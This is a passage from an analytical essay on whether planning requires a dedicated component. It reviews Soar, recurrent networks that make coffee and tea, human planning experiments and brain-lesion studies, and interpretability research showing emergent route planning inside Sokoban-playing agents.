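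Soar can plan even without the file. Programmers can write other rules for the same purpose, and Laird says that different search methods arise depending on what the agent knows about evaluating states. After enough practice, an agent could also lose the file and still build the towers it had learned to build.

### How strong is the evidence?

Soar lacks a planning module partly by design. In *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1989) include among the project's assumptions that an architecture should consist of a few mechanisms, nearly all of which take part in every kind of intelligent behaviour. They say that this biases Soar towards uniformity and simplicity, and "away from modularity". When they want a new ability, they first try to get it from the existing mechanisms, and add another only if this fails. A team that started with the opposite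 assumption might have included a planner from the start.

However, Soar's designers added parts when they thought they needed them. In 1989, Soar kept all its long-term knowledge in one memory. By 2022, it had separate memories for skills, facts and past experiences, as well as reinforcement learning and the spatial-visual system, but still no general planning module. This is some evidence that its existing mechanisms were good enough for planning, at least in the tasks its developers tried.

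Planning the path of a robot arm is a partial exception, because it involves continuous movement in space, which if-then rules handle badly. Laird describes a recent project, MAST, that leaves this work to the spatial-visual system. The agent then compares the possible paths and picks one that suits its task, such as a quick or cautious one. So a specialised part may be the best way to do some kinds of planning, even if planning in general does not require one.

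Soar's developers have used it for more than puzzles. *Robo-Soar* (1991) describes a system with a robot arm and a camera that could plan, react to events, take advice and learn, without any special-purpose modules. In the 1990s, TacAir-Soar, which had more than 8,000 rules, flew simulated American military aircraft and could change its mission during the flight. Some Soar agents have run for 30 days without interruption, though they were not necessarily pursuing one distant goal.

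People chose these tasks and supplied much of the knowledge for them. Laird writes that researchers tend to treat success on several tasks as proof of a general ability, and that Soar agents do well when restricted to specific, well-defined tasks. Rosie, an agent that learns new tasks from spoken or written instructions, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles but cannot get very far without close human guidance. After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird feels that essential elements are still missing.

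The agreement behind the standard model is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord have questioned whether the evidence for this consensus is good enough. One reason for doubt is that the three architectures are not independent. Rosenbloom helped create both Soar and Sigma, so it isn't surprising that they share assumptions. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three unrelated teams had each tried to build a planning module and found that they didn't need one.

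Soar uses the same process to act and to reason about its own decisions. Laird contrasts it with two other architectures, MIDCA and Clarion, which have separate modules for that reasoning. If the human mind is more like MIDCA or Clarion, the standard model could be wrong about people.

However, a single working system that plans without a dedicated component is enough to refute premise 3, whether or not human minds work the same way. Soar is such a system, if a file of rules doesn't count as a component. But people wrote Soar's mechanisms and many of its rules by hand, so its success doesn't show that training would produce anything similar in a neural network.

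## Does routine action need explicit goals?

Soar needs a description of its goal in working memory in order to plan. But people pursue many everyday goals without much planning. Few people, for example, compare ways of making coffee before they make it. Their steps still have to lead to a cup of coffee, and psychologists have disagreed about whether this requires a stored goal. One side built a model with goals and subgoals written into its design, and the other trained a neural network that had neither.

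In 1951, before either model existed, the psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out that a chain of habits, in which each action triggers the next, cannot explain most behaviour, because the same action leads to different ones on different occasions. Someone who has just put down a spoon might reach for the cream, the sugar or the cup. The right choice depends on what she is making and how far she has got, so she needs some way of keeping track of both.

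### A hierarchy of schemas and goals

In Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice's 2000 model, a hierarchy of schemas keeps track of a person's place in a task. A schema is a unit that stands for a familiar routine. "Make coffee" is near the top, "add sugar" is below it, and simple actions such as picking up a spoon are at the bottom. An active schema passes activation to the schemas below it, and schemas on the same level compete by inhibiting each other.

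Goals such as "sugar in the cup" sit between levels of schemas and control when activation can pass from the higher level to the lower. Two schemas can serve the same goal, so the model can take sugar from a packet or a bowl. A schema above the lowest level stays active until the model has achieved all of that schema's subgoals.

Cooper and Shallice also used the model to imitate human mistakes. The model left steps out when they weakened the influence of higher schemas on lower ones, and repeated steps when they weakened the competition within a level.

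In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut objected that this approach assumed too much of what it was meant to explain. The model makes each schema wait for the right earlier actions but specifies no mechanism for the waiting. Its designers also supplied the hierarchy, so the model does not learn it. Botvinick and Plaut then described a waiter with three regular customers, who take zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar. A single "add sugar" schema cannot vary with the customer, while separate schemas do not capture that the routines share most of their steps.

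### A network that makes coffee and tea

Botvinick and Plaut's alternative was a small neural network with 39 input units, 50 hidden units and 19 output units. Most of the inputs describe the object the network is looking at and the object it is holding, with features such as "packet" and "torn". The other two carry the instructions to make coffee or tea. Twelve of the outputs are actions such as pouring, stirring and signalling that the task is done, and the other seven direct the network's gaze to a different object. Each action applies to whatever the network is looking at, much as Blockhead acts on whatever its markers point to.

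The activity of each hidden unit is

*a*_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ *a*_i *w*_ij))

where *a*_i is the activity of a unit that feeds into it and *w*_ij is the weight of the connection. The hidden units receive the current inputs and also their own activity from the previous step. This loop makes the network recurrent, and it is the network's only memory. The network needs a memory because a cup of coffee with cream looks the same to it with or without sugar.

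Making coffee takes 37 steps, including changes of gaze. Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions, with the sugar added before or after the cream and taken from a packet or a bowl. They also trained it on two versions of making tea, each 20 steps long. At every step the network received the correct situation, and the training algorithm compared its action with the correct one. The network also learned from 267 single-step examples, one for each possible state of the simulated kitchen. Each example listed every action that would be plausible in that state.

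The whole process went through the training set 20,000 times, which comes to 320,000 drinks, although the network was choosing the right actions after about half of that. (It had to learn what one can do with cups and spoons at the same time as it learned the recipes, and Botvinick and Plaut note that learning can be faster when a network already has such knowledge.)

They then let the network act without correction. In 300 runs, it made no errors. The instruction was present only on the first step, so afterward the network's hidden units had to carry the information about which drink it was making. In the 100 runs without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times, each time following one of the six sequences exactly. Botvinick and Plaut retrained the same kind of network on the waiter's three orders, and it made no errors on those either.

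The activity of the 50 hidden units at any moment is a point in a 50-dimensional space, and a run of the task traces a path through it. The network performs identical actions when it adds sugar to coffee and to tea, and the two paths have nearly the same shape, but one is slightly displaced from the other. This displacement determines whether the network adds cream next or puts down the spoon and drinks.

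To test this, Botvinick and Plaut held the inputs fixed at the point where the network had just sugared and stirred the tea, then gradually shifted its hidden activity towards the pattern for coffee. The output for putting down the spoon weakened, and the output for looking at the cream carton strengthened until it was the larger of the two. The hidden pattern therefore controls what the network does. It contains the network's place in a routine, but there is no sign that it represents the finished drink. The network does not predict the results of its actions or evaluate them, so it fails the tests for planning given earlier.

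Botvinick and Plaut argued that such a network can still behave as if it had goals, since it treats the packet and the bowl as interchangeable and keeps sipping until the cup is empty. The sipping is weak evidence, because every drink in training took exactly two sips, and a network that had only learned to sip twice would do the same. A test with a larger cup could have shown whether the network sips until the cup is empty or just sips twice.

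### Slips and brain injury

Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the network's hidden units after each step to imitate distraction. When the noise was low, most errors came where one part of the task ended and another began. The network then usually carried out a whole familiar sequence at the wrong time. It might add sugar twice, or skip the sugar and go straight to the cream. Its most common mistake when making tea was to add cream, a step that belonged only to the coffee task.

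Human slips follow a similar pattern. William James described absent-minded people who went to their bedroom to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and ended up in bed. People also tend to slip from a rarer task into a more common one, and the network did this too. When training included five times as much tea as coffee, the odds of the network adding cream to tea were 0.02. They rose to 0.07 with equal amounts and to 0.15 with five times as much coffee as tea.

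The best evidence for the network as a model of people comes from its prediction about interruptions. A burst of noise midway through adding cream caused many errors when that subtask ended, but the same burst at the very end caused none. The hidden patterns for "sugar already added" and "no sugar yet" are most similar midway through, when the difference does not affect the next action, so noise can more easily turn one into the other. Botvinick and a colleague then interrupted people making coffee and found more errors after interruptions in the middle of a subtask than near its end.

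With more noise, the network began to resemble patients with action disorganisation syndrome, in which brain damage disrupts everyday tasks involving several objects. The share of the network's actions that fell outside any completed part of the task rose from 1 per cent at a noise variance of 0.10 to 11 per cent at 0.30 and 58 per cent at 0.50. In one patient, the share was roughly 50 per cent one month after the onset of the disorder, and it fell gradually as he recovered. By contrast, the behaviour of Cooper and Shallice's model changed abruptly when they weakened its hierarchy step by step.

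The network also reproduced a finding that their model had missed, that omissions make up a larger share of errors in more severely affected patients. The match is only rough. At a noise variance of 0.20, omissions were 77 per cent of the network's errors, whereas studies of patients typically find 30 to 40 per cent, but much more in the worst cases. Part of the effect comes from the 267 single-step examples. In these, picking things up, putting them down and looking around are plausible in many situations, so a badly disturbed network falls back on those actions and gets less done.

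In one noisy run, the network took the lid off the sugar bowl, put the lid down, picked up the spoon and stirred the coffee without adding any sugar. It then added cream correctly, drank the coffee and signalled that it was done. Botvinick and Plaut point out that the network tends to return to familiar behaviour after an error. It did so here, but it never added the missing sugar. This run is especially relevant to whether the network had a goal, because a person who wanted sweet coffee would probably have noticed at the first sip and fetched the sugar.

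### The critique and the reply

Cooper and Shallice published a critique in *Psychological Review* in 2006 that included further simulations of both models. They concluded that explicit schemas and goals are needed to explain how flexible human action is, even in routine tasks.

One of their objections concerned substitution, the replacement of one means with another that serves the same goal. Suppose someone has always used sugar packets for coffee and a sugar bowl for tea. If the packets run out, she can use the bowl for coffee. The hierarchical model can do this easily because both schemas, and any new way of adding sugar that it acquires, are attached to the goal of getting sugar into the cup. Nothing in the network represents that goal, so it can treat the packet and the bowl as equivalent only if training has given them similar patterns of hidden activity. Botvinick and Plaut had mentioned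 an unpublished observation that networks of this kind can swap equivalent sequences in combinations absent from training, but the published tests of the coffee network included no such case.

Unfamiliar orders of steps raise a similar difficulty. Coffee grounds, sugar and cream can go into a cup in six orders, and the training set contained two. A person could easily put the cream in first if asked. Training a network on all six would be simple, but a task with ten independent parts has more than 3.6 million orders. For a task like that, the network would have to learn something general about which parts remain to be done.

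Cooper and Shallice also objected that the network's behaviour depends heavily on its training set. Botvinick and Plaut regarded this as a strength, because experience shapes human slips too, as the experiment with different amounts of coffee and tea suggests. But researchers choose the training set without a full record of what any person has seen and done in kitchens, so it is hard to know whether a good match with human errors comes from the network or from a fortunate choice of examples. The hierarchical model has much the same problem, since its designers chose the schemas.

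In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006), Botvinick and Plaut replied that their critics had mistaken superficial details of implementation for basic matters of theory and had underestimated what recurrent networks in general can compute. This is a fair answer to any claim that such networks could never be flexible, since a network with 50 hidden units trained on six recipes might fail where a larger one trained on more varied examples would succeed.

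But the reply also makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on the particular network or its training. And if a larger network did learn to substitute freely, it might do so by learning an internal representation of the goal, even though its designers hadn't built one in.

Cooper and Shallice did not accept the reply and answered it in the same issue with a three-page response, *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*.

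### Adding goals to the network

Cooper and other colleagues later combined the two approaches. They built recurrent networks that learned from reward instead of copying a correct action at every step, and added units to represent goals. Early in learning, the networks depended heavily on the goal units to guide action. With practice, the recurrent part relied less on them to produce the routine, much as chunking allows Soar to stop searching. The goal units could still intervene, so the network could depart from its usual routine when the goal required it.

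The 2004 network showed that a system can produce a sequence dozens of steps long, and keep track of facts it cannot see, without explicit goals. The later networks suggest that explicit goals are useful when the usual sequence is the wrong one. They do not show that flexibility requires goal units, because the researchers built the units in and did not test whether training would produce something equivalent.

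Like ACT-R's goal buffer, the goal units do not plan. Botvinick and Plaut thought that planning would probably require adding a forward model, which predicts the outcomes of actions, to their network. They also speculated that much problem solving might be a kind of routine, made up of very general steps that people have practised on many other problems. If so, a network could learn to deal with an empty sugar bowl the same way it learned to make coffee, though it would need far more varied practice than six recipes.

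## How people plan, and what brain injury shows

The coffee-making network could follow a 37-step recipe. People pursue goals that take years and have no recipe, such as starting a business. If they do this without comparing possible courses of action, premise 2 is false in its strict sense. Brain injury also provides evidence on premise 3. If one part of the brain does the planning, damage to it should impair planning and leave most other abilities intact.

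### How far ahead people look

Psychologists have often studied planning through chess. Strong players look ahead, imagining a move, the reply and their answer to it. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* explains that they also remember typical groups of pieces and the moves that usually suit them. A good move alone therefore does not show whether it came from looking ahead or from memory.

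Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) measured looking ahead more directly, using a simpler game, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, far too many to memorise. The researchers wrote a program that plays it by search, exploring the most promising moves first. The program scores positions by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square empty, and like a person, it sometimes overlooks one. They then adjusted the program's settings to match each player's moves as closely as possible.

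In games among 40 people, the program predicted 41 per cent of the moves held back from the fitting, far more than random guessing. Its search also partly predicted how long people took over a move, and the squares it searched were similar to the ones people looked at. A stored list of responses would not easily explain either the timing or where people looked.

The program matched people best when it searched four to six moves ahead, counting the opponent's moves, so a depth of six covers only three of the player's own. These figures may overestimate how far ahead people plan, because the program often keeps searching after its choice is settled, whereas people tend to stop. A version that stopped earlier gave lower figures, and players also reported looking less far ahead.

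Practice made people search deeper. When thirty people played over five sessions, their estimated search depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, rose by 90 points, enough to win about 63 per cent of games against their earlier selves. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. Soar stopped searching once it had learned to build its tower, but this game has too many positions for players to learn them all. Experts were also better at remembering important patterns in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this lets them examine more positions in the same time. If so, stored knowledge helps players search instead of replacing their search.

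People also save effort by ignoring parts of the tree of possible moves. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen using two keys. Each move won or lost a known amount. Each trial required two to eight moves, and eight moves allow 256 sequences. A model that examined every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of people's choices. The best model predicted 91 per cent, partly because it tended to stop exploring a sequence when it met a large loss.

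This shortcut, known as pruning, cost some of the volunteers money. In one group the large loss was 70, and accepting it could lead to a win of 140. People often took the loss when few moves remained, but tended to avoid it when it came deeper in a long sequence. This group pruned about as strongly as another group, for whom the loss was 140 and avoiding it cost nothing. Huys and colleagues concluded that people prune by reflex rather than by deciding what is worth considering.

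A habit also interfered with people's planning. One box was usually worth visiting, despite a loss of 20, because the next move could then bring the large win. With only one move left, people still went there about 40 per cent of the time, even though they could no longer reach the large win and the other key would have won them 20.

Four to six moves is not a fixed limit on how far ahead people plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people were given problems that required looking one to eight steps ahead. At each depth, the model that best matched people's initial plans searched exactly as far ahead as the problem required.

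A plan of eight steps could cover a goal that takes ten years, because a step can be any size. "Train as a nurse, then work abroad" has only two steps and could cover a decade, with the details left until later. These experiments measure planning horizons in steps, so they show that people can search but not how much searching a long-term goal involves.

### A task that separates planning from habit

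In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which every trial works like the rats' devaluation test, and gave it to 17 people in a brain scanner.

Each trial has two steps. The person first picks one of two symbols, A or B. Picking A leads to a red pair of symbols 70 per cent of the time and to a blue pair 30 per cent of the time. Picking B reverses these odds. The person then picks a symbol from that pair, and the symbol may or may not pay out. The chances of a payout drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

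Suppose someone picks A, lands on the blue pair against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A led to a reward. A model-based planner becomes more likely to switch to B, because B usually leads to the blue pair. If the planner valued both pairs at 0.5 before the trial, and the win raises blue to 0.6, then

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

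value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

People used both model-free and model-based values. In the model that best fitted their choices, the median weight was 61 per cent on model-free values and 39 per cent on model-based ones.

The scans were more surprising. Earlier work had linked the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, to model-free learning. But activity there reflected both kinds of value, and the model-based share was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner. (A scanner averages over very many cells, so separate groups of cells could still lie side by side.)

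Planning gives almost no advantage in this task. In simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), a planner with the best possible settings won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8 per cent. Random choice won on 50 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same problem. So people who don't plan in this task may be able to plan but see no reason to.

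Some habits also look like planning. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that remembers only which pair it saw on the last trial and whether it won. From reward alone, it learns four responses:

| Last trial | Next choice |
| --- | --- |
| Won with the red pair | A |
| Did not win with the red pair | B |
| Won with the blue pair | B |
| Did not win with the blue pair | A |

After picking A, landing on blue and winning, this agent switches to B, as a planner tends to. But it is a lookup table with four entries and never computes where A or B will lead. A more sophisticated agent, called latent-state, estimates which pair is currently more rewarding and has a fixed response for each of the two possibilities. It won about as often as the planner in a simplified version of the task.

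Researchers can sometimes tell these agents apart by fitting models to long runs of choices. They can also change the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the links occasionally swap, so that A starts leading mostly to the blue pair. The fixed responses then stop working, but a planner only has to update its model. Akam and colleagues accept that people who hear the rules in advance seem to plan. They think imitation of planning is more likely after long training, especially in animals.

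### Networks that learn from reward

A model-free training method can produce something more flexible than a habit. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) suggests that this happens in the brain. In this theory, dopamine acts as a training signal that slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The trained cortex can then learn much faster through changes in its activity, without further changes to its connections.

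To demonstrate this, they trained a recurrent network on problems with two options that gave rewards at different rates. They then froze its weights and gave it new problems. The network still tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard learning algorithms. Since its weights could not change, its memory of recent choices and rewards must have been in its activity. Training had produced a second learning procedure that nobody had programmed. But choosing between two options does not require looking ahead, so this result alone is not evidence of planning.

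The two-step task is a better test. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on it and compared their choices with those of several models. The planner and the latent-state agent both fitted well overall. But trial by trial, the networks' choices agreed with the latent-state agent rather than the planner, and further training moved them closer to the latent-state agent. Someone who looked only for the usual signs of planning could easily have mistaken these networks for planners.

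Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built a network that looks ahead, described in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. They also had 94 people find a hidden reward in small mazes and then return to it repeatedly from random places. People had 20 seconds in each maze, so time spent thinking left less time for moving. They thought longest before their first move and when they were far from the goal.

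The network faced the same choice between thinking and moving. At each step, it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or spend 120 milliseconds imagining a route of up to eight moves. It imagined a route by choosing moves as it normally would and using its own world model to predict where they would lead. It then received the imagined route as an input, along with a prediction of whether the route reached the goal.

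After training, the network spent about 30 per cent of its steps simulating routes. When a simulated route reached the goal, the network became more likely to make that route's first move, and when the route failed, less likely. When the researchers prevented it from simulating routes, it collected fewer rewards. The network therefore passes all three tests for planning given earlier. It also tended to simulate routes where people paused, but the correlation was weak (0.19) and fell to 0.07 after the researchers controlled for distance from the goal.

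Jensen and colleagues built in the ability to imagine routes, and training taught the network when to use it, so the result does not show that reward alone would produce a planner. But the added part is small, since imagining a route relies mostly on the policy and world model the network already has. One can debate whether the routine that starts and stops the imagining counts as a planning module, just as one could for Soar's comparison rules.

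Something similar may happen in brains. When a rat pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a region important for memory, sometimes fire in the order they would if the rat were running along a path. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings of these replays and found that the rats were more likely to set off in the direction of a replayed path if that path led to the goal. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues found that people's brains replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful (*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, 2023). If this is how brains plan, planning depends on regions that also store memories and control other behaviour.

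### Patients who cannot organise their errands

Brain injury provides the best evidence for a separate planning faculty. In 1982, the psychologist Tim Shallice introduced the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move beads between three pegs to match a target arrangement in a set number of moves. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did worse than patients with damage elsewhere.

In 1991, Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal injuries who scored well on tests of general ability. Two of them also did well on 13 tests that psychologists considered sensitive to frontal damage. Yet all three had great trouble with a list of simple errands in a shopping street, and with dividing their time between several easy desk tasks. They typically spent too long on one task and neglected the others. That people can lose the ability to organise their activities but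 keep their intelligence suggests that a distinct part of the brain does the organising.

Later work supports part of this conclusion. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) report in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* that a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, explains patients' poor scores on several classical frontal tests but not their difficulties with a more realistic task. Those difficulties must therefore have a cause other than a loss of general reasoning.

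The patients' problem may not have been planning, however. Shallice and Burgess themselves argued that their patients formed intentions normally but later failed to recall them when nothing around them provided a reminder. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes a related problem called goal neglect, in which patients with major frontal damage break rules they understand. Someone could make an excellent plan and still fail in either way.

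The Tower of London puzzle does not isolate planning either. *The prefrontal cortex* describes the planning that the puzzle requires as a "macro-function" made up of simpler operations, many of them part of working memory. A patient who cannot keep an imagined arrangement of beads in mind will fail the puzzle, but would also struggle with mental arithmetic. *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools* points out that the puzzle also requires good visual and spatial skills, and that planning problems occur in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, which affect much more than the frontal lobes.

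The four-in-a-row game can separate some of these abilities. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) used it to compare ten people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobes) with eight patients who had damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. The median rating in the ventromedial group was about 100 Elo points below that of the other patients, a gap at which the weaker player wins roughly 36 per cent of games.

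Patients with ventromedial damage overlooked more patterns on the board than healthy people or the other patients did. They also looked less far ahead than the other patients, but the difference from healthy people could have been chance. They were not clearly worse at judging which patterns were valuable. In larger samples that included most of the same patients, those with ventromedial damage did about as well as the others on reasoning puzzles and a test of spatial memory.

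So the damage impaired this kind of planning without a general loss of intelligence. But the patients' clearest problem was overlooking things, which would also make someone worse at proofreading or driving. The sample was small, and three of the ten patients had damage in neighbouring regions. The groups did not differ on the two-step task, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the damage because none of them, including the healthy group, showed clear signs of planning in it.

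The brain therefore seems to have parts that planning relies on heavily, but no known part used only for planning. Even if researchers found one, premise 3 would not follow, because the discovery would show only how humans plan.

### Goals that last for years

People often work out some details of a day's errands before settling the overall plan. In 1979, Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth asked volunteers to plan a day of errands in an imaginary town while thinking aloud. The volunteers might work out one part of a route, notice that another shop was nearby, and change the whole day to fit it in. The Hayes-Roths called this opportunistic planning. In their model, many small processes called specialists build the plan together by adding suggestions to a shared "blackboard" and responding to what is already there.

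The anthropologist Lucy Suchman went further in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. She argued that plans are one of the resources people use as they respond to circumstances, and that plans do not control what people do. A canoeist might study some rapids from above and decide to keep left at first, but once she is in the water, she relies on her skill and responds to the current. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that a system can respond to its circumstances and still work by manipulating internal symbols. They argued that even Pengi, the program by Agre and Chapman, uses symbols to represent its situation.

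Both sides accept that the canoeist planned. They disagree about how much of her behaviour in the water the plan explains, and about what kind of process produced the plan. Suchman's argument is still a problem for a strong version of premise 2, on which a plan must determine every step towards a distant goal.

Very long goals also get help from outside the person. Someone who decides at 18 to become a doctor does not have to work out the next ten years. Medical schools have already arranged the courses in a suitable order. Exam dates tell her what to do next, older students show her how to apply for jobs, and a calendar reminds her of things she would otherwise forget. Other people did much of the planning long ago. Her own part may consist mostly of taking the next obvious step, much as a trained policy uses the results of a search that took place earlier. (Reminders of this kind might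 also help patients like those of Shallice and Burgess, whose intentions did not come back to mind by themselves.)

One conjecture in the AI safety debate is that people have general methods for dealing with their immediate surroundings, but that all their apparent long-term planning is a collection of separate habits copied from others. On this view, school leavers look at universities because that is what people in their position do. Similarly, someone who orders a cake a week ahead has learned the practice of ordering food early, without working out its consequences from a model of the world. Such habits serve distant goals because people tend to imitate those who succeed, so useful habits spread over many generations.

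The main evidence for this conjecture is introspection, which is weak evidence because people often misjudge how they reached a decision. One argument for it is that a brain that learns from reward would struggle to connect ordering a cake today with getting it next week. But people don't have to learn this from reward. A baker can tell them that cakes take a week, and people in the two-step task seem able to plan with rules they have just been told. The conjecture also does not easily explain unusual projects. A founder may copy other founders' habits, but still has to combine them for a business that nobody has run before. The laboratory evidence for search, however, comes from tasks that last seconds or minutes, so it does not refute a claim about plans that last for years.

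Some version of the conjecture is probably true of many ordinary goals. If so, people often reach distant outcomes without much search, and premise 2 is too strong. The premise is more plausible for obstacles that no habit or institution covers, such as a student's medical school closing halfway through her course. She would then probably compare a few options, and might need to look only two or three steps ahead to get back on a familiar path.

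## Planning inside game-playing networks

Researchers can read and change every activation in a small neural network, which they can't do with every cell in a working brain. This lets them rewrite a network's plan and check whether the network follows the new version. Games suit this work because the rules are simple and the whole board is visible. Game-playing networks therefore offer the clearest evidence on premise 3, that planning requires a dedicated component, and on premise 4, that trained networks have none.

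### An agent with no planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. She can push a box but not pull it, so a box in the wrong corner stays there and can make the level impossible. (Sokoban is one of the PSPACE-complete problems.)

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent to play Sokoban using only reward, and gave it no world model or search routine. The agent's network has a stack of memory layers, each laid out as a grid so that each board square has its own patch of memory. Before each move, the network runs through the whole stack several times. Each run is called a tick.

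After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of new levels. Among the rivals with built-in planning machinery, an agent that simulates the future with a learned model solved 84 per cent, a relative of TreeQN 57 per cent, and a value iteration network 56 per cent. An ordinary convolutional network, whose layers each apply the same small set of weights at every square, solved 92 per cent.

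The agent also solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers gave it extra time by forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start. Its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained with four. A designed tree search guided by a small network still solved more of the hardest levels, completing 94 per cent in ten hours, while a larger version of the agent solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes.

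Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. A well-trained policy can behave like a planner, as the delivery robot showed, so their results could not settle whether the agent planned.

### Reading the plan and rewriting it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of this kind with three memory layers and three ticks per move. They guessed that it might store its plan square by square, and trained probes to read two things about each square:

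- whether the agent will step onto the square later and, if so, from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction.

Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and had just 160 weights, so it could hardly compute a route by itself. These probes did far better than probes given only the board's contents.

The probes' outputs across the whole board formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew tick by tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the agent started with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the paths became better predictions of what it later did.

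Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the pattern their probes associated with "never" to the agent's memory for the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted to its memory for the start of the long route. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. When they edited the third layer, the agent walked the long way and solved the level in 98.8 per cent of cases, and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent.

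The box result is the more convincing of the two. Random patterns of similar strength made the agent push a box the long way only 4 per cent of the time, but sent the agent itself the long way 28 per cent, with wide variation between patterns. Almost any disturbance may be enough to change which way the agent turns at a fork.

The researchers also saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans the probes could decode accurately were also the ones that solved more levels when given extra computing time before acting.

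This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which a plan changed as if the agent had noticed a problem.

### How the network builds a route

A group at FAR.AI has since worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan inside the agent that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level. Training encouraged this pacing, which uses extra moves but gives the network more time to compute before it has to commit itself.

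*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then examined the weights. The agent's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers describe routes. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right.

Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target. The network first marks "right" on the box's square and on the square just before the target. The weights that connect the channels then copy each mark to the neighbouring square, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two lines of marks meet. Weaker connections produce turns, so a route bends only when it cannot continue straight. These weights contain part of a world model, since they encode where a push will leave a box.

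Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights that extend a route also carry a negative number back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another route grow. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In a level built to have two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but only one remained after a step or two. Cutting the connections between the two channels involved left both routes active.

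This fills the gap in the earlier evidence. When the network predicts that a route will hit a wall, the prediction lowers the route's score, which determines where the box goes. The agent therefore passes all three tests for planning. It arguably searches as well, since it can hold two routes and keep the one with the better score.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer. Whether it is one depends on how strictly we read Hubinger and colleagues' requirement of an explicitly represented objective. The numbers in the path channels work as scores, but they don't reflect a route's length, even though training penalised every step. The agent usually picks the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make it take a longer one. So part of the agent's apparent objective, the preference for shorter routes,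 is not represented in its scores.

### Is there a module in the Sokoban agent?

The planning machinery is identifiable. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. They also improved the planner by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times stronger, which let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

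The path channels make up most of the network's memory and are spread over all three layers. The same weights predict where boxes will go, extend routes and erase bad ones, so there is no boundary between world model and planner. MuZero still plays well without its search, but removing the planning from this network would leave little except some rules for choosing the next move. It seems more accurate to call the whole network a planner than to say it contains one.

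The four-premise argument fails for this agent whether or not the path channels count as a planning component. If they do, training produced a planning component that nobody designed, so premise 4 is false. If they are too spread out to count, the agent plans without a dedicated component, so premise 3 is false.

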